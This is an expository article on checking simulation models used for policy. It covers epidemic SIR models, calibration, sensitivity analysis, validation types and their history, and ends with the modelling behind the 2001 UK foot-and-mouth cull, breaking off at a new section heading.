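# How simulation models for policy are documented, calibrated and validated

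## Simulation models for policy and the steps in checking them

A simulation model is a computer program that calculates how a simplified version of a system changes over time. Its makers specify the starting point and how the parts of the system affect one another. A policy-facing simulation model is one that its makers built, or presented, to help someone make policy choices, such as whether to close schools, which herds to cull or who should get the first doses of a vaccine. Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024), in *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*, list climate science, fisheries management, transport, urban planning and military planning among the fields outside health that simulate alternative futures.

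Health departments use simulation models because they cannot run the same epidemic twice, once with schools open and once with schools closed, but they can simulate both cases and compare the results. Whether the comparison deserves any weight depends on how well the model represents the aspects of the epidemic that matter for the decision, and modellers have developed a sequence of checks to assess this.

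### Forecasts, scenario projections and counterfactuals

Forecasts and scenario projections differ in ways that matter a great deal for checking, though people often call all model output forecasts. A forecast is a statement of what the forecaster expects to happen, preferably with probabilities, such as an 80% chance that hospitals will admit between 300 and 450 patients next week. A scenario projection is a statement of what would happen under certain conditions, such as schools closing on Monday and most parents keeping their children apart. Modellers usually attach no probability to the conditions. *Mathematical modelling for pandemic preparedness in Canada* describes scenario work as answering "what if?" questions.

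The line between forecasts and scenarios is not sharp. Forecasters also make assumptions about how people will behave, but they include their uncertainty about those assumptions in the forecast. Runge and colleagues point out that modellers can turn a set of scenarios into a forecast if the set covers the main uncertainties and they weight each scenario by its likelihood.

A counterfactual estimate describes what would have happened if decision-makers had chosen differently. *The impact of long-term non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 epidemic dynamics and control* follows the real epidemic in Santa Clara County, California, up to 17 March 2020, when the county's shelter-in-place order took effect. It then simulates one course with the order starting that day and another with the order starting a week later.

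Bekker-Nielsen Dunbar, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Endemic-epidemic modelling of school closure to prevent spread of COVID-19 in Switzerland*, fitted a statistical model to daily reported cases in six age groups from February to December 2020, with weights for how often the groups meet at home, at school, at work and elsewhere. They then used the model to simulate the spring with schools open for children up to 14 and every other measure unchanged. Over 90 days, the simulation produced about 11% more cases in the whole population and 82% more among these children.

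Users can check a forecast for next week against next week's count. They can check a scenario projection this way only to the extent that its conditions come about, and some conditions, such as how well a new variant evades immunity, may remain unmeasured even afterwards. Modellers also include scenarios they know will not happen. In December 2020 the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which collects projections from many teams, asked for a scenario without vaccination as a baseline, although regulators had already approved a vaccine. Nobody can observe a counterfactual, such as what would have happened in Switzerland in spring 2020 if schools had stayed open. Most policy questions call for scenario projections or counterfactuals, so users can seldom check the answer directly and have to rely on checks of the model.

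The vocabulary varies between groups. *Redefining pandemic preparedness* records a workshop at which Marc Baguelin of Imperial College London described how SPI-M-O, the group of epidemic modellers that reports to the British government's scientific advisers, uses its terms. In SPI-M-O's usage, a "projection" extends current conditions unchanged, a "scenario" assumes that conditions change, and a "nowcast" estimates the present state of the epidemic from incomplete data.

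### The simplest epidemic model

Epidemiologists have used the same basic model since Kermack and McKendrick published it in 1927. It is a compartmental model, meaning that it tracks how many people are in each state and nothing else about them. The states are susceptible (S), infectious (I) and recovered (R), and the total population N stays constant. In the form that appears in *Analytical Parameter Estimation of the SIR Epidemic Model*, three equations give the daily change in each number:

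```
dS/dt = −β S I / N
dI/dt =  β S I / N − γ I
dR/dt =  γ I
```

The transmission rate β is the number of people whom one infectious person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible. It is the number of people someone meets per day multiplied by the chance that a meeting passes on the infection. The fraction S/N scales β down as fewer people remain susceptible. The recovery rate γ is the share of infectious people who recover per day, so an infection lasts 1/γ days on average. β and γ are parameters, the numbers that set how a model behaves.

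The basic reproduction number, R0 = β/γ, is the average number of people one case infects in a population where everyone is susceptible. It is the number of infections per day multiplied by the number of infectious days, and is unrelated to the R for recovered people. Eshtewy, Forootani and Ahangari Sisi (2026), in *Survey on mathematical modeling of infectious disease dynamics*, illustrate the model with β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1, so an infection lasts ten days and R0 is 3. Early on, the number of infectious people doubles about every three and a half days. It peaks at 30% of the population, when a third are still susceptible. By the end, about 94% have caught the disease.

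Once some people are immune, the growth of an epidemic depends on the effective reproduction number, which is R0 times the susceptible share. *Commentary on the use of the reproduction number R* explains that an epidemic grows while this number is above 1 and shrinks while it is below 1, and that the size of the number shows how far transmission has to fall. If R0 is 3, a government must prevent two-thirds of transmission to stop growth from the outset.

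R0 depends on how people live and meet as well as on biology, and Delamater, Street and colleagues (2019), in *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)*, warn against reading it as a property of the germ. It does not measure how severe a disease is or how fast it spreads, since a case might take a week or a year to cause three infections. Vaccination lowers the effective reproduction number but not R0, because R0 is defined for a population in which nobody is immune.

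The equations assume that nobody is born, dies or moves, that people become infectious the moment they catch the disease, that recovery brings lasting immunity, and that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Modellers relax these assumptions by adding compartments, such as one for people who are infected but not yet infectious.

School closure shows a limit of the simple version, because its equations can represent a closure only as a cut in β, and the modeller has to decide beforehand how large the cut is. An agent-based model, also called an individual-based model, simulates each person separately. Each simulated resident has an age, a household and perhaps a classroom or a workplace. On each simulated day, the program determines who meets whom and draws random numbers to decide which meetings pass on the infection. Modellers can then represent a school closure by deleting the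 classroom meetings, and the simulation calculates the resulting fall in transmission.

The extra detail requires the modeller to supply contact patterns for every setting, including a guess about where children go when the classroom is shut. Two runs with the same inputs can differ by chance, so the team needs many runs. Researchers have mostly used these models for "what if" questions. Of the 536 agent-based COVID-19 studies in the review *All Models Are Wrong, but Can They Be Useful?* (2026), 294 tested policies or health behaviours and nine aimed to forecast an epidemic.

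### One school-closure model, step by step

Suppose reported cases of a flu-like illness are rising by about 5% a day in a city of one million people, doubling every two weeks. The health department has 500 spare hospital beds and asks a modelling team whether to close the schools for six weeks. The team takes the three equations, splits β into parts for homes, schools and everywhere else, and represents closing the schools by removing the school part.

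**Purpose.** Before any programming, the team writes down who is deciding, which options are available, what outcome counts and over what period. Here the department is choosing between open and closed schools, and the outcome is the largest number of occupied beds over the next four months. This step catches a mismatch between model and decision that every later check would miss. A program that reproduces infections perfectly is of little help if the department needs to know about beds, because bed use depends on how many of the infected are old. Validation also needs a stated purpose. *All Models Are Wrong, but Can They Be Useful?* cites the argument of Edmonds and colleagues that a model can be valid only relative to a clearly defined purpose.

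**Documentation.** The team then records the equations, the parameter values and their sources, the data, the assumptions and the code. For health models, *Model Transparency and Validation* (Eddy, Hollingworth and Caro, 2012) recommends a nontechnical description available to anyone, and technical documentation detailed enough for an expert to evaluate the model and possibly rebuild it. It allows modellers to share the technical documentation under agreements that protect intellectual property. *Guidelines on reporting and assessing dynamic mathematical models of infectious diseases* (Chaturvedi, Bartz and colleagues, 2025) compares 53 guidance documents and groups their recommendations under seven headings: applicability, model structure, parameters and calibration, validity, uncertainty, interpretation, and reproducibility and clarity.

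Documentation lets outside readers find assumptions that the modellers no longer notice. A reader of the city's model would see that home contacts stay the same during a school closure and ask what children do while they are out of school. The Swiss team began with that assumption, wrote it down, and then tested a version in which children who lose school contacts gain household ones.

**Verification** means checking that the code does what its developers intended. With 100 infectious people, β at 0.15 and γ at 0.1, a hand calculation gives about 15 new infections and 10 recoveries on the first day, so the program should show about 105 infectious people at the end of it. With β at zero, the epidemic should die out. The compartments should always add up to one million.

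Suppose a coding error counts every school contact twice. Schools account for a quarter of transmission in the team's design but two-fifths in the program. The error would not show in the epidemic curve, because the team will scale all contacts down until the curve matches the data. But closing the schools would now appear to cut the reproduction number from 1.5 to 0.9, which would end the epidemic. With correct code, the number would fall only to about 1.13, and the epidemic would keep growing. To find the error, someone has to read the code or work out the school share by hand.

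**Calibration (fitting).** The team adjusts β until simulated cases rise by 5% a day, as reported cases do. This catches borrowed values that are wrong for this place. Delamater and colleagues cite a 2017 review that found feasible R0 values for measles from 3.7 to 203.3, depending on where and when researchers made the estimate.

Different parameter values can fit the same data equally well but predict different effects of a policy. Early in an epidemic, cases grow at the rate β − γ, the transmission rate minus the recovery rate, and many pairs of values have the same difference. If β is 0.15 and people stay infectious for ten days, R0 is 1.5. If β is 0.25 and they stay infectious for five days, R0 is 1.25. In both versions cases grow by 5% a day, so both fit the early data equally well. If closing schools cuts transmission by a quarter, the reproduction number falls to 1.13 in the ten-day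 version and cases keep growing, but it falls to 0.94 in the five-day version and cases decline. Modellers call this a problem of identifiability, which is whether the data can distinguish one set of parameter values from another. The Swiss team had this problem with people over 80. They could not separate a steady background of infections from spread between age groups, so they had to fix one value by hand.

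**Sensitivity analysis** measures how much a model's output changes when the team changes its inputs. Rerunning the model with infectious periods from five to ten days would show that the advice depends on a number that calibration did not settle. Runge and colleagues distinguish how much an input changes the outcome from whether it changes which policy does best, a question decision analysts study under the name "value of information". An uncertain hospitalisation rate might double the number of beds needed while closure remains the best policy. If an input does change which policy is best, the department knows to measure it before deciding. The method is limited because the team can vary only what it thought to include in the model.

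In **validation**, the team tests whether the model represents the city well enough for the stated purpose, using evidence that played no part in the fitting. Suppose the city had a week's school holiday after the calibration data ended. The model implies that transmission should have dropped by a quarter, but the new case counts show a drop of only a tenth, because children met in parks and at one another's houses. Correct code, a good fit and thorough sensitivity runs on the infectious period could not reveal this error, because the team had left those meetings out of the model. The team therefore revises the contact assumptions and repeats the earlier steps, as is usual in this work. Modellers use "evaluation" to cover verification, calibration, sensitivity analysis and validation.

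**Uncertainty quantification.** The team draws a thousand sets of plausible parameter values, runs the model with each and reports the spread of results, because a single best run would give the department one number of beds and a false sense of precision. Part of the spread reflects missing knowledge (epistemic uncertainty) and part reflects chance (aleatory uncertainty). Uncertainty quantification measures how widely the results vary when all the inputs are uncertain together, whereas sensitivity analysis identifies which input is responsible for a change in the result.

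In the Swiss study, the middle 80% of results from 1,000 samples had between 1.09 and 1.13 times as many total cases with open schools as under the real policy, or about 640 to 2,800 extra cases. Yet the simulated counts for that spring fell short of the reported ones, and Bekker-Nielsen Dunbar and colleagues wrote that they had focused on differences between scenarios, not on matching observations. That choice is defensible for comparing policies, but the narrow range around the ratio reflects only uncertainty about the model's inputs and is not widened by an error that every run shares.

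### Five types of validation

The most widely used scheme for validating health models comes from the same 2012 report, which Eddy and colleagues wrote for a joint task force of the International Society for Pharmacoeconomics and Outcomes Research (ISPOR) and the Society for Medical Decision Making (SMDM). The scheme divides validation into five types, which the imaginary city can illustrate.

| Type | What people do | Example |
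|---|---|---|
| Face | Experts judge the structure, data sources, assumptions and results | A head teacher reads the contact assumptions and objects that teenagers will go on meeting |
| Internal | Modellers check that the code is accurate | The program and a hand calculation both give 105 infectious people after one day |
| Cross-model | Modellers compare results with other models of the same problem | Another team's agent-based model of the city shows a similar fall in transmission |
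| External | Modellers compare results with real-world results | Simulated admissions agree with hospital records from an earlier winter that the team did not use for fitting |
| Predictive | Modellers compare results with events that they observe afterwards | The team publishes expected admissions before the closure starts, then counts the real ones |

Internal validation in this scheme is what other modellers call verification. Face validation is quick and inexpensive, but it fails when the experts share the modellers' mistake. Agreement between models is similarly weak if both teams took the infectious period from the same paper. Eddy and colleagues rate external and predictive validation as the strongest types because both compare the model's results with real-world data. Predictive validation has the further advantage that nobody can tune a model, even unconsciously, to events that have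 not happened yet.

It is also the type that modellers most often skip. *Causal evidence in health decision making* describes it as "rarely done". In 2019, a team checked PRISM, a simulation of the long-run effects of health policies, against only the other four of the five types. *Validation of the Prevention Impacts Simulation Model (PRISM)* explains that nobody had followed the real effects of the policies for the ten years or more that the test required. Even when the data arrive on time, a team can test only its projection for the policy that was adopted. If a city closes its schools, for example, the team can't test its projection for keeping them open.

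Terminology is still unsettled here too. The PRISM team counted sensitivity analysis as part of internal validation, while others treat it as a separate step. ISPOR and SMDM have since set up ISPOR's *Model Validation II Task Force* to update the 2012 guidance. One reason the task force gives is that the field has not agreed on terminology or on what validation to require.

Many published studies say their models can inform or guide policy, but fewer report these checks. Among the 536 agent-based COVID-19 studies, 354 made such a claim and 189 reported any validation. How much checking do studies document, and why do more of them claim to be useful than report checks?

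## Before 2001: what it means to validate a model

Modellers argued for decades about what validation means. In the 1960s, some defined it as proving a model true. By the 1990s, critics were arguing that nobody can prove a model of a natural system true and that modellers should stop using the word. Others kept the word but used it to mean that a model is good enough for a stated purpose.

### From proof to confidence

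Computer simulation spread in the 1950s and 1960s through operations research, which applies mathematics to practical decisions such as how to schedule jobs. Early users wrote little about checking their models. In *History of Verification and Validation of Simulation Models*, Sargent and Balci (2017) found almost no mention of it in the papers from the main simulation conferences of 1968 and 1969. They quote a critic who said in 1967 that building complex simulations and getting them to run had left no time or energy for validation.

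That year Naylor and Finger published *Verification of Computer Simulation Models*. They wrote that to validate a model "means to prove the model to be true". *Validation in Soft OR, Hard OR and System Dynamics*, by Pala, Vennix and Kleijnen, presents this definition alongside later, looser ones. But Naylor and Finger proposed validating models through a series of tests. Modellers derive the model from clearly stated assumptions, check the assumptions against data, and then compare the model's predictions with the real system. For a model of school closures, a team would state that classrooms spread infection, check this against surveys of who meets whom, and compare simulated cases with reported ones.

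Richard Van Horn still wanted simulations tested, but he no longer expected tests to prove them correct. In 1971 he defined validation as building an acceptable level of confidence in the conclusions people draw from a simulation, and he denied that any one procedure suits every problem. In 1974 the US Congress asked its auditors, the General Accounting Office, whether the computer models that federal agencies used were correct, partly because of simulations behind a plan for energy independence. The auditors published guidelines for evaluating models in 1979, and a committee of the Society for Computer Simulation wrote a definition of validation that modellers still use. Under that definition, validating a model means showing that it is accurate enough for its intended application within the range of situations it covers.

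The engineer Jay Forrester, who founded system dynamics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had tied validity to purpose from the start. His method represents a company or an economy as quantities that rise and fall and feed back on one another, as infections do in the SIR equations. *Appropriate Summary Statistics for Evaluating the Historical Fit of System Dynamics Models* (Sterman, 1983) quotes his view from 1961 that validity "divorced from purpose, has no useful meaning". In 1980 Forrester and Peter Senge proposed 17 tests of a model's structure, its behaviour and the policies it supports.

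Barlas (1994) argues in *Model validation in System Dynamics* that the order of the tests matters. Modellers should first compare each equation with what people know about the real system, then run the model under extreme conditions, and only then check whether its output resembles the historical record. A model with the wrong mechanism can reproduce the past and still make wrong predictions once a policy changes the system. Barlas also recommends finding data on a modified version of the real system and checking whether the model behaves similarly when modified in the same way. The school holiday in the imaginary city was a test of this type.

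Sterman regards agreement with historical data as a weak test, because a modeller can fit any set of data as closely as they like. Failing it still matters, though, and Sterman proposed splitting the average squared error into three parts:

```
average squared error = (mean of simulated − mean of actual)²
                      + (spread of simulated − spread of actual)²
                      + 2(1 − r) × spread of simulated × spread of actual
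```

The spread is the standard deviation, and r is the correlation between the two series. If most of the error is in the first part, the model runs persistently too high or too low, and its assumptions need to be re-examined. Sterman applied the method to a model of energy and long-run economic growth that deliberately leaves out the business cycle. Leaving out the cycle makes the year-by-year errors larger, but the extra error falls in the second and third parts and is not a flaw in a model of long-run growth.

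Equating validity with confidence makes validity depend on the user. Pala and colleagues point out that the same model could then be valid for one client and invalid for another. Users can also trust a flawed model. *[In]Credible Models* (2024) cites a trusted fishery model that overstated how fast cod reproduce. The overfishing that followed nearly destroyed the North Atlantic stock.

### The 1994 argument against validation

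The best-known attack on validation is *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994), published in *Science*. Oreskes and her colleagues were concerned with policy uses of models, including those for the nuclear waste repository proposed for Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where official documents used "validated" to mean that a model reflects the real world. They defined verification as showing that a model is true, and accepted that a programmer may be able to verify an algorithm.

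Their argument begins with closed systems, in which nothing outside the stated premises can affect the outcome. Suppose someone promises to stay at home if it rains, but when it rains they are out because of a death in the family. The promise was sincere but incomplete, since it did not allow for such events. Mathematical proofs are closed, but a groundwater model is not. Modellers have measurements from a few places and need values for all the rock in between. They average over details too fine to represent and interpret the measurements using further assumptions.

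When a simulation model disagrees with observations, something is wrong, but the modeller often cannot tell whether the central idea or a supporting assumption is to blame. When it agrees, a quite different model might have produced the same output, a problem scientists call nonuniqueness and philosophers call underdetermination. Two errors might also have cancelled out unnoticed. Anyone who concludes from the agreement that the model is true commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. If a person stays home whenever it rains, finding them at home does not show that it is raining.

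Models can only be partially confirmed. Each successful comparison with observations makes it more probable that the model is sound, especially if the comparisons cover varied conditions, but none proves it. Oreskes and colleagues wanted modellers to describe performance in neutral words such as "good" or "poor", and valued models mainly as guides to further study.

Oreskes and colleagues also criticised a routine in hydrology that resembles external validation. Modellers fitted a model to one part of the data, compared it with the other part, and called it "verified" if the two agreed. Usually they did not agree, and the modellers adjusted the model again, so the second part was also used for calibration. A good fit to past data also gave little assurance of accurate predictions. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies that compared earlier predictions with later outcomes. None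 of the models had predicted the future accurately, and in several cases the modellers had calibrated on records too short to show the full range of conditions.

The logical part of this argument applies to all of science, as Oreskes and colleagues acknowledged, so it gives no special reason to distrust simulations. The practical part is harder to answer. Simulations often have many adjustable parameters, so a good fit is easy to obtain, and governments then use them for conditions that nobody has observed. Epidemic models share both features, but their forecasts can be checked much sooner than those of waste repository models, which must cover thousands of years. New case counts arrive within days, so modellers soon learn when a forecast was wrong.

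### Adequate for which purpose?

Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, agreed that no comparison with data can show that the science in a model is true. He argued that validation shows only that a model meets performance requirements for a particular use. Modellers must therefore specify the purpose, criteria and conditions beforehand, and validate the model again if the conditions change. The philosopher Wendy Parker later developed a similar position called "adequacy for purpose". In 2019 Bruce Edmonds and colleagues distinguished seven purposes of modelling, including prediction, explanation and illustration, and argued that a model justified for one needs separate justification for another.

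Suppose a city has enough vaccine for either its schoolchildren or its residents over 65. Vaccinating the children slows the spread, and a model projects 60,000 infections among people under 65 and 10,000 among older people. Vaccinating the over-65s protects them directly, and the model projects 100,000 infections among younger people and 4,000 among older people. The modellers assume that the disease kills 0.1% of infected younger people and 5% of infected older people. Projected deaths are then 560 (60 + 500) if the children are vaccinated and 300 (100 + 200) if the over-65s are. The table adds two cases in which the projected infections are right but the assumed death rates are wrong.

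| Death rates among the infected | Under 65 | Over 65 | Deaths if children get the vaccine | Deaths if over-65s get it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the model assumes | 0.1% | 5% | 560 | 300 |
| Both twice as high | 0.2% | 10% | 1,120 | 600 |
| Higher for the young, lower for the old | 0.25% | 1.25% | 275 | 300 |

If both true rates are twice as high as the model assumes, it misses half the deaths under either policy, and a hospital that used it to plan intensive care would be badly short of beds. But vaccinating the over-65s is still the better choice, so the model is adequate for ranking the two policies. It might not be adequate for deciding whether the better policy is worth an extra cost, because it estimates the gain at 260 lives when the real gain is 520.

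In the last row, two errors cancel. The city chooses the policy the model ranks first, vaccinating the over-65s, and counts 300 deaths, exactly as predicted. Vaccinating the children would have led to 275. A model can pass a test of predicted deaths and still rank the policies wrongly. Judging a model against its purpose does not remove the problem of nonuniqueness that Oreskes and colleagues described, so the test has to match the purpose.

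Someone also has to choose the standard a model must meet. Oreskes and colleagues had already considered the idea that a model need only be adequate for a given purpose, which for the repository was compliance with federal regulations. They objected that this leaves open whether the regulations are adequate. Rykiel's rule about changed conditions raises a further difficulty for policy models, because a new policy itself changes the conditions. Modellers then have to rely on evidence about the mechanism, such as how often children meet outside school, which is a strong reason to test structure first, as Barlas recommends.

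People often quote the statistician George Box's remark that all models are wrong but some are useful. In his 1976 article *Science and Statistics*, Box drew two lessons for building models from the fact that none is correct. Scientists cannot make a model correct by adding detail, so they should look for an economical description. They should also be "alert to what is importantly wrong" rather than worry about minor errors. SAS's *Did George Box say, "All models are wrong, but some are useful"?* (2025) traces the wording. The 1976 article says that all models are wrong, and it illustrates the idea that some are useful with the straight line and the normal distribution, which do not exist in nature but give statisticians useful approximations. Box used the familiar wording in 1979.

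Which errors matter depends on what the model is used for. In the vaccine example, an error that doubles both death rates matters little for ranking the policies but a great deal for planning intensive care.

### Running many models

In *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993), Steven Bankes, a researcher at the American policy institute RAND, proposed a way to use models that nobody can validate as predictors. In the more familiar approach, often called consolidative modelling, the modeller combines established knowledge in a single model and uses it to predict how the real system will behave. In exploratory modelling, the modeller accepts that many versions of a model are plausible, runs a large number of them, and treats each result as a consequence of its assumptions rather than a prediction.

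In the vaccine example, a team working this way might try every combination of death rates from 0.05% to 0.5% for younger people and from 1% to 10% for older people, and record which policy leads to fewer deaths. Vaccinating the over-65s prevents 6,000 infections among older people but leads to 40,000 more among younger ones, so it saves lives whenever the disease is more than about 6.7 times as deadly for the old as for the young. The health department can then ask whether any credible evidence puts the ratio below that figure, which is easier to answer than how many people will die.

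Uncertainty quantification usually starts from a judgement about which parameter values are more likely. Exploratory modelling does not need these probabilities. *Robust policy analysis for complex open systems* recommends it when people cannot agree on probabilities at the outset, and combines it with methods for finding policies that do reasonably well across many possible futures.

Teams can still validate their research strategy. RAND's *Validation of exploratory modeling* lists three parts of it: the set of models the team chose, how it sampled from that set, and how it reasoned from the runs to its conclusion. The choice of models is the weak point, because a team can run only a few of the infinitely many possible versions. If every version in the vaccine example assumes that the vaccine works equally well in children and older people, thousands of runs will not show how the ranking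 changes when it works less well in older people.

### What later guidance adopted

Guidance on modelling mostly adopted the view that a model should be judged by its purpose, and kept the word "validation". Since 1996 the US Defense Department has required its simulations to go through verification, validation and accreditation. The US Navy defines accreditation as official certification that a model is acceptable "for a specific purpose". In health, Eddy and colleagues describe five types of validation, which provide evidence but not proof. The first heading in Chaturvedi and colleagues' guidance on epidemic models is applicability.

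Attempts to replace the word "validation" had less success. Oreskes (1998), in *Evaluation (not validation) of quantitative models*, argued for the neutral term "evaluation", which many modellers now use alongside "validation". Epidemic scenario projections resemble exploratory modelling because each result depends on stated assumptions. However, the standard checks still mainly test a particular model, whereas exploratory modellers would also have to justify their choice of a whole set of models.

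Modellers who agreed that validity depends on purpose did not always state the purpose or test against it. Rykiel found that the most common problem with ecological and environmental models was that their makers did not say what the validation criteria were. At a simulation conference in 2016, Sargent asked several employees of software vendors how often the models they worked on were checked. Models for the Defense Department and some large companies were checked because those clients required it. For other clients, Sargent's impression was that about half of the models received adequate verification and validation, a quarter some but too little, and a quarter none. Those shares are rough because they come from a few conversations in an exhibition hall.

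## 2001: models and the foot-and-mouth cull

In the spring of 2001, the British government had little time to validate models of foot-and-mouth disease, a highly contagious viral infection of cattle, sheep, pigs and other cloven-hoofed animals. The disease was spreading between farms faster than officials could slaughter the infected herds. Researchers fitted models to the epidemic while it was still growing, and ministers used the results to decide whether to kill apparently healthy animals on farms next to infected ones. The University of Warwick's *Impact* page on one team's work describes this as probably the first use of real-time modelling as an aid to policy. People still disagree about whether the extra killing helped.

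### The epidemic and the culls

Vets confirmed foot-and-mouth disease at an Essex abattoir on 20 February 2001. By then at least 57 farms had it, according to the National Audit Office's *The 2001 Outbreak of Foot and Mouth Disease* (2002). Sheep were the main carriers. They often show no obvious signs, and farmers and dealers kept moving them through markets until the government halted livestock movements on 23 February.

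The traditional response was to slaughter the animals on infected farms and on "dangerous contacts", farms with a known link to an infected one. In March the government added two wider culls. From 22 March its teams killed sheep within 3 km of infected farms in north Cumbria and south-west Scotland. On 27 March it officially began the contiguous cull, the slaughter of animals on farms sharing a boundary with an infected farm. The government aimed to kill the animals on an infected farm within 24 hours of the report and those on neighbouring farms within 48 hours. From 26 April officials could exempt some cattle and rare breeds. Vets confirmed the last case on 30 September.

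The National Audit Office counted more than six million animals killed, over four million for disease control and over two million for welfare reasons. Critics put the total at about ten million. The contiguous cull accounts for only part of either figure. *Accuracy of models for the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic* (Tildesley, Deardon and colleagues, 2008) lists 2,026 infected farms and 3,619 contiguous ones from the government's records, although officials did not always separate neighbours from other dangerous contacts. Of the sheep killed for disease control, 28% were on infected farms and another 25% died in the 3 km cull, so neighbouring farms account for less than half.

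### The modelling teams

Scientists at the agriculture ministry were running predictive models by early March. On 11 March the minister said in an interview that he was "absolutely certain" the disease was under control. The next day his scientists reported internally that there might be 1,000 to 2,000 cases in all. This account comes from the main official inquiry, *Foot and Mouth Disease 2001* (Iain Anderson, 2002), whose author is not the modeller Roy Anderson. No standing committee existed to bring in outside scientists, who became involved because the chairman of the Food Standards Agency stepped in. The government's science group first met 35 days into the outbreak, at almost the same time as the contiguous cull began.

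One modelling team, at Imperial College London, included Neil Ferguson, Christl Donnelly and Roy Anderson. Ferguson later led work on the COVID-19 model CovidSim. A second team included Matt Keeling, and a third used InterSpread, a program that simulates spread between farms. Donaldson (2016), a former member of the science group, writes in *Lessons to be learned from foot-and-mouth outbreaks* that four modelling teams dominated the group and that the Imperial model drove the 24/48-hour policy.

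The Imperial team used data from the first two months of the epidemic to estimate how fast the virus was spreading and how much the control measures were slowing it, allowing for different contact between farms before and after the movement ban. It then simulated further measures. In April, The Scientist's *Mathematical predictions for foot and mouth disease* summarised the result as slaughtering sick animals within 24 hours, then culling in a ring of 1.5 km around them. The team's paper, *The foot-and-mouth epidemic in Great Britain* (Ferguson, Donnelly and Anderson), appeared online on 12 April, 16 days after the contiguous cull began. *Dynamics of the 2001 UK foot and mouth epidemic*, by Keeling and colleagues, appeared online on 3 October, three days after the last case. The government therefore adopted the contiguous cull before outside readers had a published model to examine.

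### How a farm infects its neighbour

The model that Keeling and colleagues built treats each farm, not each animal, as the unit that catches and passes on the disease. A farm is susceptible, infected, reported or culled. For every pair of farms the model calculates a rate of infection, which Tildesley and colleagues later wrote in this form:

```
rate from farm i to farm j = susceptibility of j × transmissibility of i × K(distance)

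susceptibility of j   = S_sheep × (sheep on j)^p_s + S_cow × (cattle on j)^p_c
transmissibility of i = T_sheep × (sheep on i)^q_s + T_cow × (cattle on i)^q_c
```

K is the transmission kernel, a curve that falls as the distance between farms grows. The team took the curve's shape from contact tracing, in which investigators work out where each farm probably caught the disease. Most infections are local, but the curve has a long tail that allows occasional jumps across the country. S and T set how easily each species catches and spreads the virus. The powers p and q make risk rise more slowly than the number of animals. With the values Tildesley and colleagues fitted for Cumbria, doubling a cattle herd raises its susceptibility by a third. The 2001 version had no such powers, so risk rose in proportion to herd size.

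An infected farm goes on infecting others until its animals are slaughtered, so a longer delay between report and slaughter makes the epidemic larger. The virus can also spread before animals look ill, which is the main argument for culling neighbouring farms without waiting for signs of disease. In the model, culling neighbours also removes farms that could have caught the disease later, which leaves a gap around the infected farm whether or not the culled animals had the virus.

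Keeling's team fitted the model to the number and approximate timing of reported and culled farms in five regions, not to which particular farms were affected. In the 2008 version the team also matched the numbers of cattle and sheep. These data only loosely constrain so many parameters, and some of the fitted values are odd. In Cumbria they make a farm with 100 cattle about 15 times as susceptible as one with 100 sheep. In Wales they make it less than half as susceptible, although cattle are biologically the same in both regions. Tildesley and colleagues attribute the differences partly to farming practices and partly to the way the formula approximates the effect of herd size, so the fitted values describe the 2001 epidemic in each region more than the virus.

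The models also identified neighbouring farms only approximately. The national livestock database gives each farm as a single point, usually the farmhouse. The modellers divided the map into cells around these points, using each farm's known area, and counted farms with touching cells as neighbours. Many farms consist of scattered fields and have more neighbours than this method counts. Ferguson, Donnelly and Anderson, in *Transmission intensity and impact of control policies on the foot and mouth*, found that the number of separate land parcels was one of the main factors explaining why transmission varied between regions, along with the mix of species and the number of animals.

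### The case against

In the best-known attack on the modelling, *Use and abuse of mathematical models* (2006), Paul Kitching, Michael Thrusfield and Nick Taylor describe a cull "driven by unvalidated predictive models" and accuse the modellers of scientific opportunism. Their complaint about validation is fair for March 2001. Nobody had tested the models against an earlier epidemic of this strain, in this sheep population, with this policy, so there was little evidence that they were adequate for this purpose.

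The data were also poor. According to a summary on the blog Virus Musings (2012), Mansley and colleagues' 2011 critique objected to the use of data from earlier outbreaks with different strains, an inaccurate livestock census and wrong biological assumptions. Later work by modellers and officials supports some of these objections. Iain Anderson's inquiry noted that the 2001 strain gave off less airborne virus than others. The June 2000 census included only 142,496 of the 188,496 farms recorded as holding livestock, and the number of animals on a farm changes during the year. Laboratories tested samples from 1,720 of the farms recorded as infected and confirmed the disease on 77% of them. Some farms counted as infected in the fitting data may therefore not have had the disease, although a negative sample does not prove this.

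Mansley, Donaldson and colleagues raise the most damaging objection in *Destructive tension*, arguing that traditional measures had controlled the spread seven days before the contiguous cull began. If so, the cull cannot have brought the epidemic under control. Reported cases peaked in late March and early April, which fits this argument because infected animals take some days to show signs and are reported later still. A speaker at a meeting in November 2002 similarly said that the instructions had reached the local disease control centres eight days after the peak (Foundation for Science and Technology, 2002).

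But the date when infections peaked is an estimate, because investigators inferred when each farm caught the virus, often from the age of the animals' lesions. And a cull that starts after the peak can still shorten the decline, because cases fall much faster at an effective reproduction number of 0.6 than at 0.9. Mansley and colleagues make a strong case against the claim that the contiguous cull stopped the epidemic from growing, but a weaker one against the claim that it saved farms in April and May.

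### The modellers' reply

Ferguson accepted in 2001 that the models might have fallen short of reality. *UK accused of overkill in fight against foot-and-mouth*, in The Western Producer, quotes him as saying that all models are simplifications and that critical experimental evidence was lacking. Keeling's group defends the culling policy on the University of Warwick's *Foot and Mouth Disease* page, arguing that early controls were clearly not enough and comparing the observed epidemic with a much larger simulated one in which only infected farms lost their animals.

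In 2008, Tildesley and colleagues, including Keeling, tried to answer the criticism that nobody had validated the model. They ran it from 23 February and checked which individual farms it infected, using data that had not been used to fit it. It correctly identified only 12% of the farms that reported the disease. When they compared one run of the model with another, the two agreed on 13.5%. Which farm infects which depends so much on chance that even a perfect model of this kind could hardly do better, so the low score does not count against it. This is a real test of the model under the policy the government adopted, but it does not test the model for an epidemic without the contiguous cull.

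The model predicted culls less accurately. In the short term, two runs could agree on more than 60% of the culled farms, while the model matched the actual culls on 20–25%. Tildesley and colleagues attribute this gap to vets and officials deciding case by case, whereas the model applied a fixed rule.

### One epidemic, many possible epidemics

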